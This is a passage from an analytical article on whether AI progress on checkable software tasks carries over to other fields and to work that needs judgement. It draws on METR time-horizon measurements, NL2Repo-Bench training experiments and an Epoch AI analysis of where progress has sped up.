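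This fits both Patel's doubt and Amodei's argument. RepoFactory covered 17 kinds of software but only one kind of task, and Amodei would expect such narrow practice to bring limited gains elsewhere. Large AI companies train on a much wider range of tasks. They also use reinforcement learning rather than only copying another model's runs, and the resulting gains may carry over differently.

The researchers also trained the same small model on six existing collections of software tasks, using 11,000 runs from each. Its score on NL2Repo-Bench ended between 22.6% and 25.2%, compared with 23.8% before training. Five of the six collections lowered its score on SWE-bench Verified, which tests repairs, so there was little improvement in repair that could carry over to building software. Perhaps the model had already learned most of what such collections could teach it. The results are therefore weak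 evidence about whether practice at repairing software helps a model build it.

### Progress in other fields

In July 2025, METR applied its time-horizon approach to nine benchmarks covering scientific reasoning, mathematics, robotics, computer use and self-driving. According to METR (2026), models generally improved on these at a rate similar to that on its software tasks, where the time horizon doubled every seven months. At the time, this gave some support to using software as a proxy for other work.

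But fields can improve at the same rate and still be far apart. If horizons in one field are one-sixteenth as long as in software and both double every seven months, that field is always four doublings, or 28 months, behind. Similar rates also don't show that ability carries over from one field to another. Larger models and better pre-training could have improved all the fields at once, and companies train models specifically for mathematics and computer use. All nine were benchmarks with a measurable result, so they provide little evidence about work that is hard to score.

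The comparison is also old. METR's latest estimate is that the time horizon for checkable software and research tasks doubles about every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase per year. If another field's horizon had kept doubling every seven months, it would have grown only 3.3 times in a year, and software would have pulled ahead by a factor of about three.

An Epoch AI analysis offers some evidence of such a split. Epoch AI looked for signs that AI progress had sped up and found them in three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics. It warns that the speedup may be less general than it looks, because companies have targeted these fields and answers in them are easy to check. It found no similar speedup on WeirdML V2, in which models write machine learning programs without external tools. Epoch AI suggests this may be because recent reinforcement learning hasn't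 focused on that way of working. If so, the gains didn't fully carry over even to another coding test. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML V2 results from before the first reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change.

### Tasks that need judgement

METR's November 2026 update examines whether the gains reach work that no program can grade. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks. They also included tasks that depend on judgement and are relevant to automating AI research. Newsroom America describes two of these tasks.

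In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR researchers scored the designs and judged none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

But models are improving at designing tests. A year earlier, METR rated their work "clearly below the bar", while newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar". This is hard to reconcile with the finding that no design was useful, unless a design can meet the bar without being useful.

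The failure at designing tests might also come from missing context rather than poor judgement. A design is useful to METR only if it measures something METR needs to know and can't already measure. METR's staff know far more about that than an outsider does, so a capable researcher from another field might do badly too. The philosophy task is less open to this objection, because an argument can be judged mostly from what is on the page. But experts can disagree about how good a philosophical argument is.

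METR's reviews of individual models give similar evidence. In June, METR gave Claude Mythos 5 an open-ended research task, and the model made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. The same model solved software tasks that every public model METR had previously tested had failed. METR's later reviews used more tasks of both kinds, including Sunlight, in which an agent does open-ended research and writes a report, and a restricted version of a popular contest to train a small language model as fast as possible (METR, 2026).

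METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on checkable tasks, largely because of a strong result in that contest. It still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research, though it was uncertain. There is a similar gap on real work inside companies. OpenAI reports that its models do worse on tasks set by its employees than on METR's original suite, and Naam found that horizons on such work were far shorter than the METR trend implies.

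We would expect these results if ability carries over only partly from checkable work to other work. We can't tell from them how much of the recent improvement in judgement came from practice on software, because the models also had other training, including on people's ratings of their answers. To find out, a developer would have to train two copies of a model, only one of them on software tasks, and have experts grade both on unrelated work without knowing which was which.

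Progress on judgement will probably remain hard to track. A computer can grade thousands of coding attempts overnight, but an expert may need hours to assess one proposed test, and it can take months to find out whether a research direction was a good choice. This delay also makes such work hard to use for reinforcement learning. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to stay difficult to establish.
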